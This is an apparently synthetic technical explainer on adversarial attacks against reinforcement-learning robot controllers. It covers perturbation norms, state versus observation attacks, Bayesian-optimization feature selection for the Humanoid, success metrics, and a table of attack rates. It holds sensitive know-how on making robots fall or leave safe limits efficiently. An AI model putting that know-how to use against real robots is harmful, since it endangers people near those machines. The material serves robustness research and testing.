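# Dimensionality reduction for adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning control policies

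## Learned controllers and the perturbations that make them fail

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller operates a machine, usually a simulated one, and a rule scores each step. An algorithm then adjusts the controller to raise the total score. Researchers have trained controllers this way for legged robots, drones, cars and model aircraft. An adversarial attack on such a controller is a deliberate search for a small change to the machine's physical situation or sensor readings that makes the controller fail, such as when a robot falls or an aircraft leaves its safe flight limits.

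The controller may read dozens of numbers, and searching over all of them can take more simulated trials than is practical. Dimensionality reduction shortens the search by reducing how many numbers it has to cover. The simplest way is to find the influential ones and change only those. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, did this for a simulated robot called the Humanoid.

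### The Humanoid and its policy

The Humanoid has a torso, two legs and two arms. According to the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* documentation, its task is to walk forward as fast as possible without falling over. Xiong and colleagues ran it in PyBullet, an open-source robot simulator. The simulator's state consists of 47 numbers that describe the robot's body, and the controller receives an observation of 44 numbers. Each number in the state or the observation is called a feature.

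*Humanoid V1*, a reference page for an early release of a sister version built on the MuJoCo physics engine, helps explain the count. It gives the full state as a vector of 47 positions and velocities. The Farama Foundation lists 23 velocities, which leaves 24 positions. The observation in that version omits the robot's two horizontal coordinates, because they grow without limit as the robot walks and their absolute values don't matter. It also adds several hundred derived quantities, such as the inertia of each body part, bringing the total to 376 numbers. A ranking of influential features for one simulator's Humanoid therefore does not apply to the other's.

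The controller is a policy, a function π that maps an observation to an action, here the 17 torques at the robot's joints. At each step the simulator computes the observation oₜ from the state sₜ, the policy maps oₜ to an action aₜ, and the simulator computes the next state, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ). A rollout lasts up to 1,000 steps. Policies on real robots work in much the same way. In *Keep on Going* (2025), a policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, outputs target joint positions, and simpler controllers convert those into torques.

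Each step also earns a reward rₜ, which for the Humanoid is higher when it moves fast and uses little energy. The return is the sum of the rewards over the rollout, usually with later steps discounted: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is slightly below 1. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of attacks and defenses).

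Return is a poor measure of whether a robot fell. If a robot earns one point a step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, a full 1,000-step walk has a return of about 100, and a walk that ends in a fall at step 100 still has a return of about 63. Xiong and colleagues therefore judge safety separately from return. They count a Humanoid rollout as a failure if the robot's height does not stay above 0.78. The policy under attack, called the victim policy, stays fixed throughout.

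### How small is a small change?

Any controller fails if an attacker can disturb the robot enough. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of four-legged robots, gives the example of applying a 10,000-newton force to a 50-kilogram robot, from which an engineer would learn nothing. Attackers therefore keep perturbations within a budget, ε, which requires a way to measure the size of a change to many features at once.

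Take three features, say body height, forward tilt and one knee angle, and the change δ = (0.001, −0.001, 0.0005). Its size depends on the norm:

- The L∞ norm is the largest single change, 0.001.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squares, 0.0015.
- The L0 norm is the number of features changed, 3.

If the whole change is applied to height instead, δ = (0.0015, 0, 0). The L2 norm is still 0.0015, but the L∞ norm rises to 0.0015 and the L0 norm drops to 1. An L∞ limit of 0.001 allows only the first change, an L0 limit of one feature allows only the second, and an L2 limit of 0.0015 allows both.

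Xiong and colleagues use the L∞ norm with ε = 0.001 for the Humanoid, so each feature under attack may move by up to 0.001 in either direction. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) uses an L2 limit in its experiments. Counting changes suits environments made of discrete objects. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) attacks agents in a cooking game, where the distance between two kitchens is the number of single alterations, such as an onion placed on an empty counter. Feature selection combines counting with the L∞ norm by capping both the number of features that may change and how far each one may move.

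Using a single ε also makes sense only if the features have comparable scales, and often they don't. In the F-16 flight model that Xiong and colleagues also attacked, altitude starts between 3,272 and 3,636 feet and the angle of attack between 0.00337 and 0.00374 radians. For that model they used the benchmark's range for each variable. The walking robots came with no such ranges, so the researchers started at ε = 0.001, which they did not derive from the size of a real bump in the ground. They ran 1,000 randomly perturbed simulations for every available policy and raised ε by 0.0005 until every policy had failed at least once. The Humanoid failed at the starting value, so a smaller ε might have worked too.

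### Shifted bodies and false readings

Wu and colleagues list five things an attacker can change: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy. Researchers confusingly use "state perturbation" for attacks on either the environment or the observations, although the two are physically quite different.

A true state perturbation changes the physical state of the body. The attacker takes a state sₖ from a safe rollout, replaces it with a nearby state s′ such that ‖s′ − sₖ‖∞ ≤ ε, and continues the simulation from there. For example, the Humanoid's torso might be a thousandth of a unit lower at step 300, with one knee turning slightly faster. The policy then receives accurate observations of the altered body. Xiong and colleagues define the attack this way and compare it to a bump on the ground that shifts a robot or mild turbulence that displaces a jet.

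Ordinary push tests have the same form but are much larger. *ADP* (2026), a study of humanoid walking, suddenly changes the velocity of the robot's base by 3 meters per second in one of four directions. That is 3,000 times the velocity change that ε = 0.001 allows, though on a different robot. Wang and Liu restrict the shift further, allowing it only at the start of an episode and only to an arrangement that the original environment could have reached. Such an attacker needs no connection to the robot while it runs.

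An observation perturbation falsifies the readings the policy receives, normally at every step, without changing the body. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the current definition in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*. The attacker adds δₜ to the observation oₜ, with ‖δₜ‖∞ ≤ ε, the policy computes aₜ = π(oₜ + δₜ), and the physics continues from the true state sₜ. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) define their attack the same way in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, although they use the term "state perturbations" in the title.

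In practice, a perturbed observation represents a faulty sensor or an intruder in the software between the sensor and the controller. Fan and colleagues tested the second case on a small wheeled robot, altering the encoded camera image and the speed and turning readings before they reached the policy. At ε = 0.1, the robot left its indoor track in 17 of 19 segments, while random changes within the same budget caused no exits in five segments. Shi and colleagues chose which features of a four-legged robot's observations to attack by how realistic an error would be, rather than by how much influence each feature has. They falsified only the estimate of the body's orientation, which is often wrong in the field, and left the joint sensors untouched because modern ones have negligible error.

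An attacker who shifts the Humanoid's state once chooses 47 numbers, while one who falsifies its readings at every step of a full rollout chooses 44 × 1,000 = 44,000. However, a state shift can put the robot into a posture from which no controller could recover, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that some of the states they found may be of this kind. An observation attack does damage only through the policy's badly chosen actions. A feature that matters greatly under one attack may matter little under the other. For example, the policy might barely respond to a false height reading, while a real drop in height brings the robot closer to falling.

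Both can occur at once in real deployments. Shi and colleagues combined false orientation readings with pushes and hazardous user commands. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) reports that this combination succeeded in cases where attacks through a single channel had failed.

### Why access decides the price of a feature

A white-box attacker can read the structure, weights and gradients of the victim's network. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of access. The attacker picks a loss J, for instance the distance between the policy's new action and its original one, and computes the gradient of J with respect to the observation o. For the Humanoid, that gradient consists of 44 slopes, one per feature. A single backward pass through the network produces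 all of them, so doubling the number of features would hardly change the amount of computation. The simplest attack moves every feature by the full budget ε in the direction of its slope, giving o + ε·sign(∇J).

A black-box attacker can only run the system and observe what happens. To estimate the same kind of slopes for the Humanoid's state by changing one feature at a time, this attacker needs 48 rollouts, one unperturbed and one per feature. Each rollout can last up to 1,000 steps, and the estimates hold only near a single state. Trying every combination of the two extreme values for each feature would take 2⁴⁷ rollouts, about 140 trillion. Xiong and colleagues worked under these conditions and allowed 40 rollouts per state. They used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past trials and uses it to choose the next one. However, their attacker can restart the simulation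 from any state, which nobody can do with a robot in the field.

A policy's gradient describes its action at the current step, but a walking robot may fall 200 steps later. Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier white-box attacks for this reason, noting that a policy can often compensate for one bad action. Their own attack trains a second policy against the victim's long-term reward, with a learned mask that weights the features. The consequences of a one-time shift of the body also depend on the physics f, which can't be read from the policy's weights, so even a white-box attacker may have to run trials.

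There are also intermediate kinds of access. Fan and colleagues distinguish attacks by whether they need the victim's gradients, its critics (networks that predict future reward or safety cost), extra queries to it, a written safety rule, or recordings of its normal behavior. Their attacker has only the recordings, 20 episodes per victim, and a copy of the task environment to practice in. It trains a substitute policy and uses the substitute's gradient, which again covers every feature at once. Other black-box attackers, as Schott and colleagues describe them, are trained networks that output a perturbation at each step without any gradient from the victim, so the trials go into training the attacker. *SEBA* (2025), which presents an attack on policies that read camera images, reports queries during training and during the attack separately, and a fair comparison of query use needs both counts.

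### What counts as success

Studies of these attacks report several different quantities, often under the same name.

| Measure | Unit of counting | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that turn unsafe | One simulated run from one perturbed state | Xiong and colleagues |
| Loss of return | One episode, attacked at every step | Zhang and colleagues; Schott and colleagues |
| Number of falls | One episode, ten per setting | Zhang and colleagues |
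| Safety cost | Violations summed over an episode | Fan and colleagues |
| Share of steps with a chosen action | One step, a success if one action component lands in a target range | *SEBA* |

The different denominators are enough to make these success rates incomparable. Xiong and colleagues report a 2% attack success rate for the Humanoid, counting every simulated run, including the exploratory ones made while the search is still learning. At 40 runs per state, even this low rate averages 0.8 failures per state. An attacker who needs only one failure would care about the share of states with at least one, which can't be calculated from the 2% rate.

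Attacks can rank differently by the falls they cause than by their effect on reward. Zhang and colleagues compare two attacks that each made a four-legged robot fall in four of ten episodes on flat ground, yet the mean reward was 0.623 under one and 0.777 under the other. That difference is fairly uncertain, given only ten episodes and standard deviations of 0.328 and 0.197. Shi and colleagues train their attacker to cause failure directly. They point out that the rewards of walking robots mostly concern performance, such as keeping to a commanded speed, so an attacker that minimizes reward may end up with a slow robot that never falls.

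An attack can make a policy less safe while raising its return. When Fan and colleagues increased the attack budget in a simulated drone task, the mean safety cost per episode rose from 8.68 to 256.14, and the mean return rose from 829 to 964. Total safety cost can also be a misleading measure. In another drone task, larger budgets caused up to 94% of episodes to end early. Total cost per episode fell because the drone had less time to violate safety constraints, but violations per step kept rising.

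Even the definition of a fall varies. Zhang and colleagues count a fall when any part other than a foot touches the ground within a 400-step episode. For the Humanoid, failure means a height of 0.78 or less at some point in a run of up to 1,000 steps. A robot that brushes the ground with one hand and walks on would therefore fail only under the first definition.

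## What changes when fewer features may be perturbed

Limiting an attack to nine of the Humanoid's 47 features rules out most of the possible perturbations, but it also makes the remaining ones easier to search. The measured success rate reflects both effects, which can be separated with a little mathematics.

### More features never weaken the best attack

Let S be the set of features that the attacker may change, and let D(S) contain every perturbation δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for the features in S and δᵢ = 0 for the others. Let m(δ) be the safety margin of the resulting run, which Xiong and colleagues call the safety reward. For the Humanoid, the margin is the robot's lowest height during the run minus 0.78, so a margin of zero or less means failure. The best attack on S is the perturbation in D(S) with the lowest margin.

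Now let T be a larger set that includes all of S. Every perturbation in D(S) is also in D(T), because the attacker can leave the extra features at zero. The lowest margin on T is therefore at most the lowest margin on S:

min m(δ) over D(T) ≤ min m(δ) over D(S)

This holds for any policy and any simulator, including nonlinear ones, and under both the L2 and L∞ norms, provided the two attacks have the same ε. If an attacker gets a larger ε in exchange for perturbing fewer features, neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other, and the argument no longer applies.

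The inequality also holds for each state separately. If some change to nine features makes the Humanoid fall from a given state, that state remains vulnerable when all 47 features may change. So if the share of states with a known failure drops when an experiment adds features, the search has missed some failures, and the policy hasn't become safer.

The same caution applies to attacks on neural networks in general. Silva and Najafirad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, describe an attack as maximizing the network's loss over a bounded set of perturbations. The exact maximum is usually too hard to compute, so attackers use heuristics, which give only a lower bound on it. A successful perturbation may therefore exist nearby even when a heuristic attack fails.

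### How much strength do the weak features add?

That depends on the norm. Suppose a robot has 40 features and fails when the weighted sum of their changes, w₁δ₁ + … + w₄₀δ₄₀, exceeds some threshold. Eight features have a weight of 1 and the other 32 have a weight of 0.1. The largest sum an attacker can produce is:

| Budget | Eight strong features | All 40 features |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ limit of ε | 8 × ε = 8ε | 8ε + 32 × 0.1ε = 11.2ε |
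| L2 limit of ε | √8 × ε = 2.83ε | √(8 + 32 × 0.1²) × ε = √8.32 × ε = 2.88ε |

Under L∞, perturbing only the eight strong features keeps 8/11.2, or 71%, of the full attack's strength. The limit applies to each feature separately, so the weak features together add about as much as three strong ones. Under L2, the limit applies to all the features combined, and the best attack perturbs each in proportion to its weight. It barely changes the weak features, so perturbing only the strong ones keeps 98% of the strength.

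Xiong and colleagues use L∞, under which perturbing fewer features reduces the largest effect an attack can have. If the threshold in this example were 10ε, an attack on only the eight strong features could never succeed, however many runs it had, while an attack on all 40 could.

### Random trials gain almost nothing from selection

Now let the attacker pick perturbations at random under the L∞ limit, drawing each change uniformly between −ε and ε, and set the failure threshold at 4ε. With only the strong features, a trial succeeds when eight such draws add up to more than 4ε. Rescaling each draw to lie between 0 and 1 turns this into a sum above 6, which by symmetry is as likely as a sum below 2. The probability is

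(2⁸ − 8 × 1⁸)/8! = 248/40,320 ≈ 0.62%

With all 40 features, the 32 weak ones add a small random amount to the sum, with a standard deviation of 0.1ε × √(32/3), or about 0.33ε. This amount is as likely to help the attacker as to hurt, but failures lie far out in the tail of the distribution, where a little extra spread makes them more common. Averaging over the added amount gives a failure rate of about 0.72%, so dropping the weak features would make random search slightly worse.

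Researchers who tune machine-learning systems have long used the same fact. *Bayesian Optimization in a Billion Dimensions via Random Embeddings* (Wang, Hutter and colleagues, 2016) recounts an earlier argument that random search benefits when only a few inputs matter, even if nobody knows which ones. Points drawn at random across all the inputs cover the few that matter just as densely as points drawn across those few alone. A real robot could have exceptions, such as a feature that isn't weak and tends to prevent a fall when perturbed. Leaving that feature unperturbed would help a random attacker.

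Under an L2 limit the result is very different. Take a perturbation of length ε in a random direction. Its typical effect (the root mean square) is ε times the length of the weight vector, divided by the square root of the number of features:

- On the eight strong features, it is √8/√8 × ε = 1.00ε.
- On all 40, it is √8.32/√40 × ε = 0.46ε.

When a random perturbation covers all 40 features, on average 32/40 of its squared length is in the weak features, which contribute very little. Perturbing all 40 instead of only the strong features therefore reduces the typical effect, and it reduces the chance of causing a failure much more. With a threshold of 2ε, about 1.7% of random directions cause a failure when only the strong features are perturbed, compared with about one in four million when all 40 are.

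### What a guided search gains

In this example, selecting features under L∞ weakens the best attack and does not help random trials. If selection raises the success rate, it must be because a guided search, which uses past results to choose the next trial, learns faster with fewer features.

A very simple guided attacker might have 40 runs per state, the same budget as in Xiong and colleagues' work, and see the margin after each run. It does one unperturbed run, moves each feature by ε on its own to measure the effect, and then spends any remaining runs moving all the features at once in their harmful directions. With the eight strong features, the measurements take nine runs. Each later run produces a sum of 8ε, double the threshold of 4ε, so the attack succeeds in 31 of the 40 runs, or 78%. With all 40 features, the measurements alone would take 41 runs, so the measured success rate is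 zero, even though the best attack on all 40 is 40% stronger than the best attack on the eight. A more sensible attacker would start combining features before measuring every one, which would narrow the gap.

Xiong and colleagues achieved a 2% success rate on the Humanoid using Bayesian optimization on nine selected features, compared with 0.38% for random perturbations. The guided attack had both a learning procedure and a smaller set of features, so we can't tell from this comparison how much feature selection contributed. Measuring that requires running the guided search with different shares of the features kept, which the researchers also did.

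### Why a Gaussian process needs more trials as features are added

Xiong and colleagues' Bayesian optimization models the safety margin with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs have correlated results. A common formula for the correlation between the results of two perturbations x and x′ is

k(x, x′) = exp(−½ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²/ℓᵢ²)

The lengthscale ℓᵢ sets how far feature i has to move before the old result is of little use in predicting the new one. An acquisition function scores possible next trials using the model's predictions and their uncertainty. Xiong and colleagues use expected improvement, the average amount by which a trial would beat the best result so far, counting any worse result as zero improvement.

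Points get further apart as features are added. If every feature's allowed range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, two random values of a feature have an average squared difference of 1/6, so two random perturbations of D features have an average squared distance of D/6. If every lengthscale is 0.5, the correlation at that distance is exp(−D/3). This is about 5% for nine features, which is low but usable, and about one in six million for 47 features. With 47 features, each trial therefore gives information only about nearby points, and the model's predictions everywhere else depend on its starting assumptions.

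In *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024) show that with lengthscales of 0.5 and 18 inputs, their model needed about 3,000 trials before it differed visibly from one that treats all trials as unrelated. With 24 inputs, 5,000 trials weren't enough. They also prove that when a model treats trials as unrelated, expected improvement favors points close to the best one so far, so a supposedly global search stays in one small neighborhood.

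Bayesian optimization can also degenerate into random search. To choose the next trial, the software starts from several random candidates and moves each one uphill on the acquisition function. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, found that in many dimensions this function is often so flat that the candidates don't move, and the program runs one of the random starting points. A guided attack would then do about as well as random trials.

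The lengthscales pose a separate problem, because the search has to estimate them from the same few trials. Tang, Muthyala and Paulson (2026), in *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*, point out that the fit to the data depends on the lengthscales only through the distances between pairs of trials. Two trials have one distance between them, which can't determine two lengthscales. Ten trials have 10 × 9/2 = 45 distances, so with more than 45 inputs some combinations of lengthscales fit the data equally well but may give different predictions for new trials.

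This is very close to the Humanoid's situation. The robot's state has 47 features, and Xiong and colleagues start each search with ten random trials, which give only 45 pairwise distances. A model with one lengthscale per feature would therefore begin the guided phase unable to determine all the lengthscales. An eleventh trial brings the number of distances to 55, so this failure is no longer mathematically certain, but Tang and colleagues show that the data can still provide very little information about some of the lengthscales. With nine features, the first ten trials already provide five distances per lengthscale.

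### Does well-tuned Bayesian optimization still have this problem?

Xiong and colleagues wrote that naive Bayesian optimization does not scale with the number of features, which was the common view in 2020. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the evidence for this view. In theory, the shortfall from the best possible result grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and in practice naive versions can do worse than random search when there are more than ten inputs. Papenmeier and colleagues mention a widely believed limit of about 20. An attack on nine features is below both figures, while an attack on all 47 is well above them.

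Since 2024, several groups have shown that much of the difficulty came from default settings. Hvarfner and colleagues changed the model's starting assumption so that typical lengthscales grow with √D, where D is the number of inputs, just as distances between points do. At their setting, which corresponds to a lengthscale of about 0.5 for six inputs, the model's correlation between two points at the average squared distance is about 14% for any number of inputs. With this change, standard Bayesian optimization matched or beat specialized methods on most of their realistic tasks. The largest of these had 6,392 inputs, the weights of a linear controller that maps the MuJoCo Humanoid's 376 observed numbers to its 17 torques.

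That is a serious challenge to feature selection, since it suggests that a better model might have coped with all 47 features. But it isn't clear how far the result carries over. Hvarfner and colleagues also tested functions in which only four or six inputs matter and the rest have no effect, which is the situation feature selection is meant for. SAASBO, whose model assumes that few inputs are important, did best on average on these functions. The standard method with longer lengthscales came second and ran in a small fraction of the time SAASBO took.

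A search can succeed without identifying which inputs matter. On a task with 388 inputs, Hvarfner and colleagues' method outperformed its competitors but did not consistently identify the three inputs that earlier work had singled out as especially active, so ranking the features by its fitted lengthscales would have given poor results.

Researchers disagree about why the tuned methods work. Papenmeier and colleagues credit local search for the successes at around 1,000 inputs, and think the model itself fits poorly. The variant they recommend generates some candidates by changing about 20 randomly chosen inputs in the best points so far. They also warn that two popular benchmarks have a simple structure that favors long lengthscales. Doumont and colleagues replaced the usual model with a nearly linear one, which matched the best methods with 1,000 trials on tasks with 60 to 6,392 inputs.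 They consider global optimization nearly impossible when there are about as many trials as inputs, and suggest that the search succeeds because it stays in regions where a linear approximation is good enough.

A linear model may suit an attack that changes each feature by at most 0.001, but with 47 features it has 48 unknowns, more than the 40 runs available per state. Limiting the attack to nine features reduces the number of unknowns to ten.

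Tang and colleagues simplified the model further by giving all inputs a single shared lengthscale. On test functions with 100 inputs of differing importance, this usually found better solutions than separate lengthscales did. Separate lengthscales did better when the differences between inputs were extreme, with lengthscales drawn from a range whose upper end was up to 199 times its lower end. Feature selection makes sense only if some features matter far more than others, so an attacker with good reason to use it may also have good reason to keep separate lengthscales.

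Two other papers from 2026 found limits to the √D adjustment. *Rethinking Trust Region Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (Tang and Paulson, 2026) tested it on functions of 50 and 100 inputs, using a method that searches small regions one at a time. The adjustment brought little improvement, apparently because it made the model too smooth for such small regions. *Regime-Adaptive Bayesian Optimization via Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports that the adjusted method did badly on functions that behave differently in different regions, including some with only six or ten inputs. A walking robot may behave this way too, since a small change in when a foot lands can determine whether it recovers or falls.

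None of these studies searched for failures of a trained controller with 40 runs per state. Most of the large benchmarks allowed up to 1,000 trials, and all of them measured the best value found, whereas an attacker may care about the number of failures found. On current evidence, a default Gaussian process with a few dozen trials should search 47 features poorly, and a well-tuned one should do better. It is still unknown how much of the advantage of selecting nine features would remain over a well-tuned search of all 47, but an attacker could find out for a given robot by running both.

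### Sumo wrestlers with different bodies

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studies attacks on policies for two-player games between simulated robots. The attacker can't alter the victim's state or readings, but it controls the opposing robot, whose joint positions the victim observes. No ε limits those positions, and the attacker trains by reinforcement learning for 20 million time steps. The experiment therefore differs from a feature perturbation attack, though it is sometimes taken as direct evidence that policies with more attackable features are more vulnerable.

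In the game Sumo Humans, each of two humanoids tries to stay standing longer than the other, and the attacker controls 24 of the numbers the victim observes. Against three victims, the attacker won 88%, 62% and 45% of games, mostly by kneeling in a stable position in the middle of the ring. Opponents that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1%. Sumo Ants has the same rules but uses four-legged robots, and the attacker controls only 15 of the observed numbers. Gleave and colleagues report that the attacker performed poorly there, with a much lower win rate. In a later reimplementation, described in *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the attacker won 70%, 12% and 36% of games against three humanoid victims and failed against every ant.

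The direction agrees with the subset argument, but that argument doesn't apply here, because neither game's set of possible attacks contains the other's. The games also differ in more than the number of dimensions. An ant on four legs is harder to topple than a humanoid on two, whatever its policy observes. Gleave and colleagues also tuned their training settings on Sumo Humans and a soccer game, then used them unchanged for the ants, so the ant attack may have failed partly because the search was worse. They describe their attack as a lower bound on how exploitable a victim is. Even with the number of dimensions fixed at 24, win rates range from 12% to 88% across the two sets of experiments.

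How strong an attack looks also depends on how draws are scored. Gleave and colleagues give the attacker a negative reward for a draw, whereas *Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022), which attacks the same games with a different method, reports wins and ties together. An attack that mostly forces draws would look weak under the first method of scoring and strong under the second.

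In another experiment, Gleave and colleagues kept the bodies the same. In You Shall Not Pass, one humanoid tries to run past another, and the attacker, playing the blocker, won 86% of games without standing up. The researchers then fixed the victim's readings of the blocker's position at typical starting values, which left the attacker no readings to manipulate. The victim then won 99% of games against the same attacker, but an ordinary blocker's win rate against it rose from 47% to 78%. The attacker had trained only against the victim with working readings, so a new attacker might still learn to trip the victim with fixed ones.

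## Black-box search followed by random-forest feature selection

The calculations so far are for an attacker who already knows which features are influential. Xiong and colleagues identify these features by first running an attack that can change every feature, which produces both safe and unsafe runs. They then train a random forest, a large set of decision trees, to tell the two kinds of run apart. A second attack changes only the features that contributed most to the forest's decisions.

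Both attacks use the same search. It needs a number that falls as a run gets closer to failure, because a "safe" or "unsafe" label alone would not guide the search until it found the first failure.

### From a safety rule to a score

The score is the safety margin from the previous section, which for the Humanoid is its lowest height during the run minus 0.78. Any condition of the form a < b gives a margin b − a in the same way. Longer rules join several conditions, and the score joins their margins:

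- "A and B" takes the smaller margin, min(A, B), because one broken condition is enough to break the rule.
- "A or B" takes the larger margin, max(A, B), because one satisfied condition is enough to satisfy it.

The Hopper, a one-legged robot, must keep its height above 0.8 and its pitch below 1, so its score at each moment is min(height − 0.8, 1 − pitch). At a height of 1.1 and a pitch of 0.9, the margins are 0.3 and 0.1, and the score is 0.1. As with the Humanoid, the score for a whole run is the lowest value reached during it.

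This scoring scheme follows Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*. In one of their examples, a drone must stay below 3 meters when its battery is below 30%. This means that the battery must be above 30% or the altitude below 3 meters, so the score is max(battery − 0.3, 3 − altitude). With a 20% battery at 4 meters, the margins are −0.1 and −1, so the score is −0.1. The drone is a meter too high, but the score is only slightly negative because the max compares meters with fractions of battery charge.

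Mixed units could seriously distort the score in the F-16 model. Its rule requires an altitude above 0 feet and an angle of attack between −0.1745 and 0.7854 radians, so the angle's margin can never exceed 0.48. If the score is the smallest margin in raw units, as the definition implies, altitude can affect it only in the last half foot above the ground. A jet diving through 3,000 feet could score as well as one in level flight. Dividing each margin by the width of its allowed range would reduce the problem.

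### Ten random trials, then thirty guided ones

The attack takes one state from a safe run and searches for the allowed perturbation with the lowest score. It tries ten random perturbations, fits a Gaussian process to the results and uses it to choose 30 more, one at a time. It repeats this for each state, so a run of 1,000 steps requires 40,000 simulated runs.

To calculate the correlation between two perturbations' scores, Xiong and colleagues used the Matérn kernel, the default in a software library called scikit-optimize. It allows the score to vary less smoothly than the formula in the previous section does. In the library's example run, shown in scikit-optimize's *bayesian optimization* guide, the kernel has a smoothness setting of 2.5, which gives

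k(r) = (1 + √5·r + 5r²/3) · exp(−√5·r)

Here r is the distance between the two perturbations after dividing each feature's difference by its lengthscale.

For any untried perturbation x, the model gives a predicted score μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). The search picks the x with the highest expected improvement. *Understanding an Acquisition Function Family for Bayesian Optimization* (2023) gives the formula for finding a minimum, and *On Practical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a margin ξ, the least improvement worth having. Together they give

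EI(x) = (b − ξ − μ(x)) · Φ(Z) + σ(x) · φ(Z), with Z = (b − ξ − μ(x)) / σ(x)

where b is the lowest score so far, and Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and density of the standard normal distribution. The first term rewards a low predicted score and the second rewards uncertainty. Xiong and colleagues set ξ to 0.01 for every system, whatever the units of its score.

Suppose the attack changes a single feature, with its allowed range rescaled to between 0 and 1. Before any trials, the model has a lengthscale of 0.5 and predicts a score of 0.10 everywhere, with an uncertainty of 0.03. The first trial, at 0.8, scores 0.04. If ρ is the correlation between the scores at 0.8 and at a candidate value, the updated prediction for the candidate is 0.10 + ρ(0.04 − 0.10) and its uncertainty is 0.03·√(1 − ρ²).

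| Candidate | Correlation ρ | Predicted score | Uncertainty | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.054 | 0.019 | 0.0010 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.081 | 0.028 | 0.0004 |

The candidate at 0.9 has the best prediction, but it is so close to the first trial that a large improvement is unlikely. The one at 0.1 is uncertain but has a poor prediction. The search would choose the third candidate, 0.5. If that trial scores 0.02, the prediction at 0.1 drops from 0.081 to 0.048, its uncertainty drops from 0.028 to 0.021, and the search recalculates expected improvement with b = 0.02.

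According to the documentation for scikit-optimize's *skopt.gp_minimize*, the number of calls includes the ten random ones, so anyone repeating the attack with this library needs 40 calls, not 30. By default, the function also switches among three ways of choosing the next trial, so the user has to request expected improvement explicitly.

Expected improvement doesn't quite match the attacker's goal. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, derives it by assuming that one trial remains and only the best result matters, whereas Xiong and colleagues count every failure. Their robot simulations also stop at the first violation, so a failed Humanoid run probably scores only a little below zero, which leaves little room for later trials to score lower than the first failure. An attacker who wants many failures could instead choose the trial with the highest probability of scoring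 zero or less, which is Φ(−μ(x)/σ(x)) under the same model.

### One model for a score with kinks

Gaussian processes with common kernels assume a smooth function, but min and max create kinks where a different margin becomes the smallest or largest. Ghosh and colleagues tested how much this matters by searching for the minimum of max(sin w + 0.65, cos w + 0.65), for w between 0 and 10. They ran the search 15 times, each with five random trials followed by 50 guided ones. With separate models for the sine and the cosine, the search converged to the minimum after about five guided trials every time. With one model for the combined function, it took more than 35, and in five of the 15 runs it never reached the minimum.

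The same problem appeared with trained controllers. For one that has to drive a simulated car up a hill, guided search with a single model found fewer failures than random testing. Ghosh and colleagues solve this by fitting a model to each margin and combining the models' pessimistic estimates with the same min and max operations.

Xiong and colleagues fit a single model to the whole score. That may have hurt the attacks on the Hopper and the F-16, whose rules have several conditions. The Humanoid's rule has only one condition, but taking the lowest height over time can also produce kinks in the score. A small perturbation may move the lowest point from one stride to another. Fitting a separate model for each condition wouldn't help with these kinks.

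### How much does guidance add?

The table shows the percentage of simulated runs that became unsafe. Each random attack had 40,000 runs. The second part of each name is the algorithm that trained the policy. A platoon is a line of cars that must keep their distance from one another.

| System | State features | ε | Random | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, A2C | 12 | 0.001 | 1.29% | 2.18% |
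| Hopper, PPO | 12 | 0.001 | 0.41% | 5.27% |
| Hopper, TRPO | 12 | 0.001 | 1.71% | 1.97% |
| HalfCheetah, A2C | 17 | 0.02 | 0.36% | 9.43% |
| HalfCheetah, ACKTR | 17 | 0.02 | 0.90% | 14.54% |
| HalfCheetah, DDPG | 17 | 0.02 | 1.63% | 11.84% |
| HalfCheetah, PPO2 | 17 | 0.02 | 0.38% | 4.68% |
| HalfCheetah, SAC | 17 | 0.02 | 4.40% | 5.88% |
| HalfCheetah, TRPO | 17 | 0.02 | 0.77% | 4.83% |
| Ant, A2C | 29 | 0.0075 | 0.17% | 1.26% |
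| Ant, DDPG | 29 | 0.0075 | 0.42% | 4.43% |
| Ant, PPO | 29 | 0.0075 | 1.47% | 11.78% |
| Ant, SAC | 29 | 0.0075 | 2.82% | 14.83% |
| Ant, TD3 | 29 | 0.0075 | 5.79% | 12.79% |
| Pendulum, DDPG | 2 | Benchmark's range | 0.03% | 8.72% |
| Four-car platoon, DDPG | 7 | Benchmark's range | 0.01% | 3.82% |
| Eight-car platoon, DDPG | 15 | Benchmark's range | 0.72% | 4.13% |
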